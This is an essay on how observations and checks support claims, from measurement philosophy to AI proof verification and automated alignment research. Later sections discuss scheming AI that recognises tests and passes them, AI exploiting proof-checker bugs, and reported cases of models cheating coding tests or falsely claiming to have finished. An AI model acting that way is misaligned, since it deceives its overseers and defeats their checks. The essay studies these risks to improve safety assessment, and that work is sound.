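Norwood Hanson argued in 1958 that seeing is "theory-laden", meaning that what people see depends partly on what they already believe. Instrument readings are theory-laden in a slightly different sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on observation explains using a thermometer. A nurse's reading of 39°C supports the claim that the patient has a fever only if a thermometer of this kind, used in this way, indicates body temperature accurately enough. The nurse may rely on this assumption without ever having thought about it.

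Hacking thinks philosophers exaggerate the role of theory in observing with instruments. Engineers need theory to build a microscope, but biologists learn to use one by practice. Chemists kept trusting the field emission microscope's pictures of molecules even after physicists had reversed their account of how it formed them. A reading depends on the instrument responding in a regular way to the thing of interest, and it can do so even when people are wrong about why.

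Hanson's own concern, that expectations affect what people see, needs a different remedy. In 1875 Arthur Worthington began studying the splashes of falling drops by eye, and he drew them as symmetrical. When he switched to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find that the splashes were irregular. Some of his old drawings also showed lopsided splashes, but he had dismissed those as accidents.

Scientists sometimes have to assume part of a theory in order to test it. This is a problem only if the assumption guarantees a favorable result. Robert Millikan designed an experiment with charged oil drops on the assumption that electric charge comes in equal units. But the drops' charges might not have been multiples of any single unit, and the experiment would have shown that.

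The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed to a further difficulty. A theory *T* predicts a result *P* only with the help of other assumptions, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, about the instruments and conditions:

(*T* and *A*₁ and … and *A*ₙ) ⇒ *P*

If a prediction turns out to be false, at least one of the premises it was derived from is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. An astronomer who finds that a star isn't where the theory predicted can blame the telescope instead of the theory. Hacking presents Duhem's thesis as implying that nobody ever has to reject a theory.

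Scientists can often test the other assumptions separately. In the 1920s, Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge and Hans Pettersson's in Vienna disagreed about whether certain elements emit charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Observers in both laboratories watched a screen for faint flashes where particles struck it. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from elements such as silicon, and Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick went to Vienna and had the assistants watch the screen while he changed the equipment without telling them. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate whether or not particles could reach the screen, so the error was in their counting.

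### Data and phenomena

*Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes data, such as thermometer readings or photographs, from phenomena, such as the fact that lead melts at about 327°C. People can usually observe data, but have to infer phenomena from them.

To find the melting point of lead, an experimenter puts powdered metal in a thin tube with a temperature sensor on the outside, heats it, and notes the reading as soon as the tube changes color. The readings differ slightly each time. Suppose that five trials give 327.3, 327.6, 327.4, 327.8 and 327.4°C. Their mean is 327.5, a number that none of the readings matches. The standard error, which expresses how far the mean is likely to be from the true value because of random variation, is

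*s* / √*n* = 0.2 / √5 ≈ 0.09

where *s* is the standard deviation of the readings and *n* is how many there are. The experimenter reports that lead melts at 327.5 ± 0.1°C. Nobody observed this. It follows from the readings if the many small causes of error act independently, are about equal in size, are as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, and simply add up.

It also requires that nothing shifts all the readings in the same direction. If the sensor always reads two degrees too high, the mean moves to 329.5 and the standard error stays the same. A thousand more trials with that sensor would not expose the fault.

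Choosing which data to count also matters. In April 1912 Millikan wrote "Publish" beside his data for one oil drop. He then calculated an electric charge that disagreed with his other results, wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out without explanation. Scientists can have good reasons to discard a measurement, such as a faulty instrument, but if they discard it only because the result is unwelcome, the remaining data will agree better than they should.

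Bogen and Woodward argue that theories explain phenomena, not data. A theory of how lead atoms hold together may explain why lead melts near 327°C, but no theory could explain why a particular reading was 327.4°C, because that reading also depended on the purity of the sample and the experimenter's reflexes. A phenomenon should also appear in different kinds of data, since an effect that appears with only one technique may well be an artifact. In 1973 physicists at the CERN laboratory in Europe found evidence of weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction between particles, in about 100 of 290,000 photographs of particle tracks. An American laboratory found such evidence in 8 of about 330 electronic records.

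On this account, it hardly matters whether anyone can "really see" a melting point. Sensible questions about a measurement concern its sources of error, which vary from case to case. I doubt that van Fraassen's distinction between the observable and the unobservable would add anything to them.

### Weber's gravitational waves

Chadwick could test the Vienna assistants because he knew that a screen that no particles could reach should show no flashes. When scientists look for something that nobody has detected before, they may not know what a working instrument should show. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress. According to the summary in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017), scientists call an instrument good because it produces good results, and call the results good because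 they come from a good instrument.

Collins's best-known case is the physicist Joseph Weber, who was the first to claim to have detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Weber's detector was a heavy metal bar, which a passing wave should set vibrating very slightly. Other groups built detectors and did not find the signals, so either their detectors were not good enough or Weber was wrong. To find out which detectors worked, the physicists apparently had to know already whether there were waves to detect. Collins concluded that experiments alone could not settle the matter, and that scientists escape this circle through an agreement that comes from outside the experiments.

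Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the history and philosophy of experiments, replied that calibration breaks the circle. An experimenter can give the bar a small electrical push of known size and see whether the detector registers it. If the detector misses such pushes, the experimenter can tell that it is a poor one without knowing whether gravitational waves are reaching it.

In notes on a Cardiff University page, Collins argues that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept this test, since an electrical push might not affect the bar as a gravitational wave does. Physicists also tried disturbing a detector with gravity by moving masses near it, but Weber could have objected that the pull of a nearby mass differs from a wave from a distant source.

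Collins is right that calibration rests on an assumption about the substitute signal. But physicists can test how a metal bar responds to different disturbances without first deciding whether Weber had detected anything, so the reasoning need not be circular. Other evidence against Weber did not depend on calibration. He claimed to have found simultaneous signals in data from two detectors, but according to an account in Nautilus, the two sets of data were recorded four hours apart. A method that finds coincidences where there are none has failed in much the same way as the Vienna assistants. By 1975 the consensus among physicists was that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated.

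Physicists have since detected gravitational waves with the much more sensitive LIGO and Virgo instruments, but some circularity remains. They infer the properties of colliding black holes by fitting models based on general relativity to the signals, in conditions where the theory has had little testing, so they can't simply use the results to confirm the models. Instead, they check that subtracting the fitted signal leaves only noise, and that the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal give consistent results. These checks are partial oracles, because a model can pass them and still be wrong.

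### Three levels of claim in a laboratory report

A report on the melting point of lead might contain three kinds of claim, which need different support.

| Level | Example | What can check it | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument reading | The sensor read 327.4°C on the third trial | The instrument's record, or a second person watching the display | Nobody misread or altered the record |
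| Phenomenon | Lead melts at 327.5 ± 0.1°C | Repeated readings, preferably with different instruments | The lead is pure, the sensor responds to its temperature, and errors are random and not all in one direction |
| Explanation | Lead melts there because of how its atoms hold together | Tests of the theory's predictions for lead and for other materials | Everything in the row above, a correct calculation from the theory, and no rival theory that fits as well |

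Measuring the melting point of lead, which is about 327°C, mainly tests whether a prediction of that temperature is correct. It is a much weaker test of the explanation behind the prediction, because two theories may predict the same melting point, and an AI system that predicted the right temperature for the wrong reason would pass. If a theory predicted 340°C, the measurement would count against it, but, as Duhem argued, a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is wrong. A physicist would have to rule out impure lead, a faulty sensor and a mistake in the calculation before blaming the theory.

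For Ada's conductive films, the currents, voltages and X-ray signals were readings, and the conductivity was a phenomenon inferred from them. Higher conductivity did not by itself explain why one recipe worked better than another. People may also accept every reading and still disagree about the phenomenon. For example, critics of A-Lab, another robotic laboratory, disputed whether its X-ray patterns showed that it had made new materials.

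## The case for relying on results that can be checked

A check usually covers only part of the work, but people who favor checkable results argue that nobody has to trust the AI system within that part. The system may know more than its users, make many mistakes or give a misleading account of what it did, but its proof is valid if a sound checker accepts it. Developers can also use the same check to score millions of practice attempts. On this view, developers should train AI systems on tasks that have dependable checks, and people should rely on the results, and perhaps let the systems act more freely, to the extent that those checks cover the work.

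### Verifier's law

Wei stated the part about training as "verifier's law" in July 2025. The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei adds a prediction that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Five properties make a task easy to verify in the relevant sense:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
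- Scale: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to the same problem, not just pass or fail them.

One of Wei's examples has all five. The problem is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can quickly confirm that the eleven do not overlap and all lie inside the outer hexagon, then measure the outer hexagon's side. A side of 3.94 is better than one of 3.95, so the program can select the better of two imperfect attempts and build on it. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes many solutions and develops the best-scoring ones, works on problems of this kind.

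A proof checker either accepts a formal proof or rejects it, so a single proof gets no graded score. Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems does give one. That average is useful for comparing two models, but it doesn't show which of two failed proofs of the same theorem came closer.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in *Verifiability* (November 2025) by comparing AI with earlier computing. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether somebody could write exact rules for it, as with bookkeeping. Karpathy thinks the best predictor now is whether an AI system can practice the job. Practice requires a setting where the system can start again (resettable), make many attempts (efficient), and have each attempt scored automatically (rewardable). Without these conditions, the system has to imitate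 people or rely on skills that happen to carry over from other tasks.

Efficiency and reward overlap with Wei's list, but the chance to start again is not on it. A program can return a chess game to an earlier position any number of times, but a surgeon cannot repeat an operation on the same patient, even if the result is quick and easy to measure.

Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include increasing the time people spend watching videos. A program can measure this exactly, but watching more may not be good for viewers. The three conditions therefore determine whether developers can train a system to raise a score, not whether it is worth raising. Wei's list is stricter on this point because it requires the check's results to correlate with the quality of the solution.

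### Preparing a check in advance

Some answers can be checked using only the rules of the task. A program can check a completed Sudoku by confirming that it keeps the printed digits and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. For other tasks, Wei suggests doing some of the checking work beforehand. Checking someone else's code by reading it is tedious, but once somebody has written thorough tests, a computer can run them on any solution. LeetCode, a website for programming practice, judges its users' answers this way.

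Preparation can also make a check easier without making it trivial. Wei's example is the request "Name a Dutch soccer player". With an accurate list of famous Dutch players, a program can confirm many correct answers immediately, but somebody still has to look up any name that is not on it, since the list leaves out less famous players.

The effort pays off when many attempts share it. If preparation takes time *P*, and each check then takes time *c*, the time per attempt over *n* attempts is

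*P* / *n* + *c*

Maintainers spent 40 hours describing what makes a good solution to one FrontierCode task. They would have gained little from this if they had wanted to judge only one solution. If the description is used to judge 10,000 attempts, the work comes to 14.4 seconds per attempt.

A proof checker can check a proof of an unsolved problem without an answer key, as long as it has an exact statement of the theorem. The project behind *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) produced such a statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before anyone had a proof. The people who wrote it did not have to know whether the hypothesis was true. Perhaps the greatest attraction of relying on checkable results is that people can specify and check work they could not do themselves.

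Translating an argument into a form that a computer can check may still take a lot of work. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes a short proof that relies on an obvious fact. If a computer can run a certain test quickly, it can also quickly run the test on several slightly altered inputs and report whether any passed. An earlier post on the same proof didn't mention this step, but formalizing it for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, turns out to be very complicated. An update to the post notes, however, that OpenAI had meanwhile released a Lean proof of a result in the same field that had seemed out of reach for this reason.

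### What a check adds to training and search

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards compares the score of each attempt at a problem with the average for its group. A common version expresses the difference in units of the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. The result is the attempt's advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

where *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, *m* is the group's average score and *s* is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, as in the earlier example of an algebra problem, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The larger the advantage, in either direction, the more strongly training adjusts the probability of that attempt.

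| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalize |

Training reinforces rare successes most strongly, so a model can learn even when most of its attempts are wrong. But if no attempt passes, the model learns nothing, however good the check is. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight attempts in a group about 92% of the time. Groups of 64 lower that to about 53%, but require eight times as many attempts.

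Developers therefore need problems the model can sometimes solve. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), describes systems that make up their own mathematical conjectures, use a proof checker to sort them and gradually move on to harder ones. A proof checker can also score individual steps, so a model can learn from parts of an unfinished proof.

A good check is useful after training too. Suppose that a model is right only 1% of the time on a hard problem. Someone who picks one of its answers at random will almost certainly get a wrong one, and asking for the most common answer may be no better. With a sound check, the same person can keep trying until an answer passes. The probability of at least one right answer in 300 independent attempts is

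1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This calculation assumes that the check never accepts a wrong answer. If the check accepted one in every hundred wrong answers, about half of the answers that passed would be wrong.

It also depends on the 1% chance applying to the problem at hand. A model with a 1% chance on every problem will solve about 95% of them within 300 attempts each. Another model might have the same average because it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, in which case 300 attempts would be no better than one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts with solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. That is still an impressive number of results, but the AI failed to solve most of the problems even though a computer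 could in principle have checked a proof of any of them.

### A ranking of checks

In their work on AI systems that carry out scientific research, Ding and colleagues argue that people can trust a discovery only as far as there is an independent check on it. They rank the checks available in different fields in eight tiers.

| Tier | Check | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| I | A proof checker | Theorem proving |
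| II | Tests that a computer can run, or scores for steps in the work | Coding |
| III | A physical instrument or a simulator | Robotic laboratories |
| IV | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| V | A stand-in score, such as one from a trained reward model | Automated research loops |
| VI | The judgment of a human expert | People working with AI |
| VII | Weak signals, such as agreement among AI agents or their logs | Teams of AI agents |
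| VIII | A model's own judgment | One language model grading another, or itself |

The order depends on whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true (soundness) and on how hard it is for the AI system to pass without being right. Nobody can persuade a proof checker to accept a wrong proof, but a persuasive argument can mislead an expert, and hidden instructions in a text can manipulate a language model that grades it. An automatic test therefore ranks above an expert's careful reading. The ranking is based on how independent the check is of the work, not on how difficult or prestigious the field is.

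This is a sensible way to compare kinds of check but a poor guide to particular ones, because an independent check, which a system can't argue its way past, may still not be thorough. METR had software maintainers review AI-written fixes that had passed their projects' tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The tests were in Tier II and the maintainers in Tier VI, yet the maintainers caught faults that the tests had missed. A passing test shows only that the program behaved correctly on the inputs tested.

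Ding and colleagues also warn against assigning one tier to a whole system. Each claim needs its own tier, because people can easily extend their confidence in a well-checked claim to an unchecked one. For example, an AI system that runs a telescope may make a good decision about where to point it, which the next observation can confirm, and then misinterpret the light it records.

### What the proof checkers established

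The two leading examples from 2026 are both in Tier I. Before people could rely on the 17 million lines of Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, they had to know whether the formal statement was right, whether the code compiled, whether it proved that statement and not some other, and whether the proof was valid.

To answer the third question, volunteers put the statement from Mathlib in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that the new theorem matched it exactly. The Lean and Mathlib communities also had the proof checked from an inert, exported record of its steps, so that any harmful code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Rubinstein looked for unproved assumptions, since anyone can "prove" a theorem in Lean by adding it as an axiom. The proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

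Proof checkers are programs, so they can have bugs. Lean relies on a small core program, called the kernel, to accept or reject each proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen one do so unless somebody asked it to.

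Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Checkers by different programmers may still share a misconception, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Breitner therefore created con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as nearly all of mathematics does. Within a day, con-leche and several checkers without such a guarantee had accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

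Five days after the first release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also made with Claude. Its theorems were word for word the same, so nobody had to vet their meaning again. Rubinstein ran it through six checkers in five hours, and all six accepted it.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The result concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to calculate certain quantities from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, both are sums of many products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a 20 × 20 matrix, and the only difference is that some products in the determinant have a minus sign. Mathematicians know a shortcut for the determinant, in which the number of operations grows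 only as a fixed power of the matrix's size, *n*. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof establishes a minimum number of operations of

2^(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *c* and all large enough *n*. Any fixed power *n*ᵏ equals 2^(*k* log *n*), with logarithms to base 2. Since (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*, no fixed power is enough. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's proof gives a slightly lower minimum, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, and that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations. There is still a wide gap between what is necessary and what is known to be enough.

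A day after the two proofs were released, Aaronson, a leading expert in the field, understood little of either but was already satisfied that both were right. Both came with Lean code, which Aaronson considers a much stricter standard of correctness than journals normally require. The proofs appeared to use similar techniques, so their agreement alone would have been weaker evidence than it seems, but Lean checks each proof independently of the other.

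Mathematicians have begun to require proofs to be checked by computer before publishing them. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster announced three results on the equations of fluid flow but held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). This caution seems wise, since OpenAI has had to retract three of the papers in its October release because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

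A checker cannot answer the first of the four questions, whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Some mistakes are easy to notice. If somebody accidentally writes a false statement, the AI system will fail to prove it because no valid proof exists. The dangerous mistakes leave the statement true but weaker than intended. For example, Xena describes a paper from OpenAI's release that claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Proving the corollary was also an achievement, but somebody who knew only that "the proof is checked in Lean" would have wrongly believed that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture itself.

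Checking the statement is easiest when a trusted library already defines all its terms, as one did for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, another open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebraic object. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Xena knows of nobody who has carefully checked those for the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a wrong definition that left out one of the groups would have made the list incomplete and the theorem false. But the proof would not expose an extra entry that didn't belong on the list.

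Even a Tier I result therefore depends on a judgment from a lower tier, usually an expert's reading of the statement. People may have to read anything from a few lines to more than 10,000, but not 17 million. The main benefit of a proof checker for overseers is that it reduces the part that needs human judgment to an amount people can manage.

### Whether progress follows checkability

A person can rely on a checked proof without knowing how AI systems became good enough to find it. Verifier's law is a claim about how AI systems improve, and it is harder to establish. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has since solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without most of the five properties would have difficulty becoming popular. If researchers mainly measure progress on checkable tasks, they will mainly see progress on those tasks,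 regardless of how much AI improves at others.

The prediction that AI will solve every solvable and easily verified task is also hard to test, because anyone can say that an unsolved problem is impossible or needs more time. Wei makes a more definite prediction that AI should solve problems with all five properties within a few years. Few unsolved theorems have all five, since a proof normally earns no partial credit.

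*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It counts 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields. In each loop, an AI system attempts tasks, has the results checked and uses them to improve its training data, tools or internal settings. The paper uses its own five-point scale to grade the usual check in each field, from strongest to weakest: tests and exact answers (1), simulation (2), reproduction of a published result (3), laboratory work with an instrument (4) and an expert's opinion (5). Fields graded 1 to 3 had 53 of the 55 loops. Fields with weaker checks tended to have fewer loops, with a rank correlation of −0.75, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering.

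Tan and colleagues tested whether researchers simply build loops where models are already good, using the 17 fields for which they had models' scores on exam-style questions. After they adjusted for those scores, the correlation between the weakness of a field's checks and its number of loops was still −0.67. After they adjusted for the strength of the check, the correlation between exam scores and loops fell from 0.64 to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant. But with only 17 fields, a correlation of 0.45 could easily reflect a real effect.

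The most telling cases are economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy. Models' exam scores in these fields were similar to those in fields with many loops, but the five fields had only one loop between them, for a narrow task in law. Law and medicine are large markets, so lack of demand probably doesn't explain the difference. Legal liability and the difficulty of getting private records may be part of the explanation.

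This study supports the law less than its correlations suggest. The researchers graded the checks themselves, and a count of loops measures what people have chosen to build, not how fast AI is improving. Ding and colleagues also found a very different pattern in AI systems that do scientific research, where most of the work is in areas with weak checks. The two findings are compatible if demand leads people to build AI systems for all kinds of work, but only systems with good checks can improve by practicing on their own.

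Evidence from ordinary jobs counts against a strong version of the law. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated AI responses to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from across the American economy. Most tasks were open-ended, with no answer key. A response counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

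A worker's rating is a weaker check than a test, because the worker may miss errors in a response that reads well. Mertens and colleagues also kept only tasks that an earlier AI model had judged suitable for AI help. They did not sort the tasks by how easy they are to check, so we can't tell from their figures whether the more checkable ones improved faster. But the gains were broad, so if training on checkable tasks was responsible, much of what the models learned must have carried over to other work. Karpathy thinks such carry-over is possible but unreliable.

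Training data also matters. In a 2026 talk that Dubach quotes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". Dubach gives the example of chess, which OpenAI's GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. Chess was equally easy to check for both models, so checkability cannot explain the difference. Dubach attributes it to what OpenAI put into training. According to Dubach's summary, Karpathy thinks AI will eventually automate everything, and verifiability mainly determines the order.

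The history of formal mathematics also suggests that a good check is not enough. Computers could check proofs decades before AI could write many of them, and the first version of Lean dates from 2013. As Hales recounts, an AI system that formalized the prime number theorem in September 2025 still needed people to help when it got stuck. By March 2026 AI had formalized a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and in May a group at Meta used AI to formalize much of the material in 26 textbooks. The models had improved over those months while the rules of proof stayed the same, and the models could build on Mathlib, to which more than 700 people had contributed nearly 300,000 theorems.

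Investment can also make a field more checkable. Each definition added to Mathlib makes the next theorem easier to state and check, and companies have more reason to pay for such work once AI can use it. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of good checks from the effect of money. The comparison with law and medicine suggests that checks have an effect of their own. Chess and formal mathematics suggest that this effect appears only once a model knows enough to succeed some of the time, just as a training program has nothing to reward when all eight attempts in a group fail.

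## The case that the most important work has no cheap or safe check

Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but no program can settle whether a new AI system is safe to release or whether a research project deserves another year of funding. Some researchers think judgments like these matter most. They worry that AI systems will produce convincing work on these questions that contains serious errors nobody finds in time.

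The most detailed version of this argument concerns alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many researchers hope that AI systems will gradually take over this work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could go disastrously wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it.

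### An assessment for each new generation

The plan goes in steps. People first build AI agents that can write code and run experiments, and satisfy themselves that these agents are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help to study a slightly more capable generation. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

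P(agent *N* + 1 is not scheming | evidence)

or the probability, given the evidence, that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers put agent *N* + 1 to work, and one of its jobs is to help assess agent *N* + 2. People do less of the research each time. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agents to manage.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a failure in which the assessment is convincing but wrong. They set aside two more familiar failures. The first AI agents might be scheming after all and undermine the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next generation, though people would at least know they had failed.

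They want the estimate to be calibrated as well as reassuring. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and anyone can check this against a few months of weather. Calibration is harder to check for AI because developers will have only a few generations of systems to compare, and a scheming system would try to look like any other.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

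Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

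A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could write down exact rules for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but people recognize buses very reliably, so developers can train a model on their answers. Bowkis and colleagues put much ordinary writing in the same group. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed, and adding reviewers does little to correct a flaw that most reviewers share.

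Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed must fill space to carry light waves. Physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Individual physicists had judged badly, but the field corrected itself because people could keep testing the idea. This kind of correction has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test with confidence.

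A safety assessment involves at least two tasks that are hard to supervise. The first is judging how much test results reveal about a powerful AI system. The most direct trials would be too dangerous, so researchers study proxies. They test whether the system answers honestly, examine its internal workings, or train a smaller model to misbehave and see whether their methods catch it. The second task is combining many such results into one estimate.

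Work that looks easy to check can also depend on decisions that are hard to check. In automated red teaming, one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and a program can count the successes. But a person or an AI agent first has to decide which behaviors to look for, how realistic to make the situation, and what counts as misbehavior. A low count may only mean that the red team tested for the wrong behaviors or in the wrong situations.

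### Why reviewers miss the errors that matter

Developers who train an AI system on human approval reward it for whatever reviewers accept. On a hard-to-supervise task, that includes errors the reviewers fail to notice.

Suppose a system's research contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. They find 115 errors and miss 85. Now suppose training on their verdicts removes all the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones. In the next batch, the reviewers find 20 errors and miss 80. They find 83% fewer errors, so the system seems to have improved enormously, but they miss almost as many as before.

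Human researchers want approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues think that training optimizes AI research for it more strongly. They also expect AI agents to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. A reviewer could easily fix the name but might never look at it. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully, and a solution for very advanced AI may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

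A flaw does more damage when it is in a measure that others rely on. People now usually choose the measures, and AI agents try to improve the scores. If agents also begin to design the measures, a mistake in one measure will affect every later study that uses it.

Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence that AI systems already misrepresent difficult work. When developers gave impossible coding tasks to two models from earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Models can therefore produce misleading work without any long-term plan to deceive. But these results don't show that reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of these errors are currently fairly easy to catch.

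### Many results that share one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing some evidence that a new agent is not scheming. The combined evidence seems overwhelming, but all ten papers may assume the same theory of why AI models behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten may mislead in the same direction.

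A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that evaluators begin with a 20% probability that a system is scheming. They give it several tests. A system that is not scheming always passes, and a scheming one passes each test with a probability of 0.2. If the tests are independent, a scheming system passes five of them with a probability of

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system which passed all five is scheming is

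(0.2 × 0.00032) / (0.2 × 0.00032 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.00008

or about 1 in 12,500.

Now suppose that all the tests assume the system cannot tell a test from real use. The evaluators are 90% sure of this. If they are wrong, a scheming system will notice every test and pass it. The probability that it passes all five becomes

0.9 × 0.00032 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1003

and the probability that the system is scheming comes to about 2.4%, or 1 in 41. That is some 300 times the first answer, from the same five results.

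| Tests passed | Probability of scheming if the tests are independent | Probability with a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.000003% | 2.4% |

After five tests, more tests of the same kind are almost worthless. The evaluators would do better to examine the assumption. If they could reduce their doubt about it from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming after five tests would fall to about 0.26%.

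This part of the argument is very strong because it does not depend on any claim about how AI systems think, and it applies equally to assessments that people write without help. Its practical importance depends on how likely the shared assumptions are to be wrong, which evaluators cannot reliably quantify. They may not even know which assumptions the studies share. Comparing the studies in pairs can miss dependence that appears only among three or more. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and notes whether they match, any two of the three facts (first coin, second coin, match) are independent, but any two of them determine the third.

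Evaluators might instead ask an AI agent to pick the few studies that matter most, so they have less to combine. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the evaluators would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### When the check itself is dangerous

Scientists usually recover from bad judgments by trying things out. Charlie Griffin, also of the AI Security Institute, doubts that alignment researchers can always do so. His paper *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes some tasks as "unsafe to verify", because the most informative test could cause the harm people want to avoid.

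Safer feedback is often less direct. In medicine, for example, the most direct way to find out whether a drug works is to give it to patients, but a patient may die if it fails. Testing the drug on cells in a petri dish endangers nobody, though the result may not carry over to the human body.

Griffin applies this to an AI system that a company wants to train to make money. The company could reward it for increasing the value of

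- a virtual trading wallet, which involves no real money;
- a real trading wallet, where bad trades cost money;
- a whole company, by any legal means.

Each successive goal is closer to what the company wants and carries more financial and legal risk. The risk rises gradually, though, and a reckless company could try even the third option several times and learn from the results. Fuzzy work can benefit from this feedback too. A document about company culture is hard to judge, but a good one should eventually help profits, and a good idea for making AI more capable should eventually raise benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that getting the feedback is fairly safe, not that a system trained this way would be safe.

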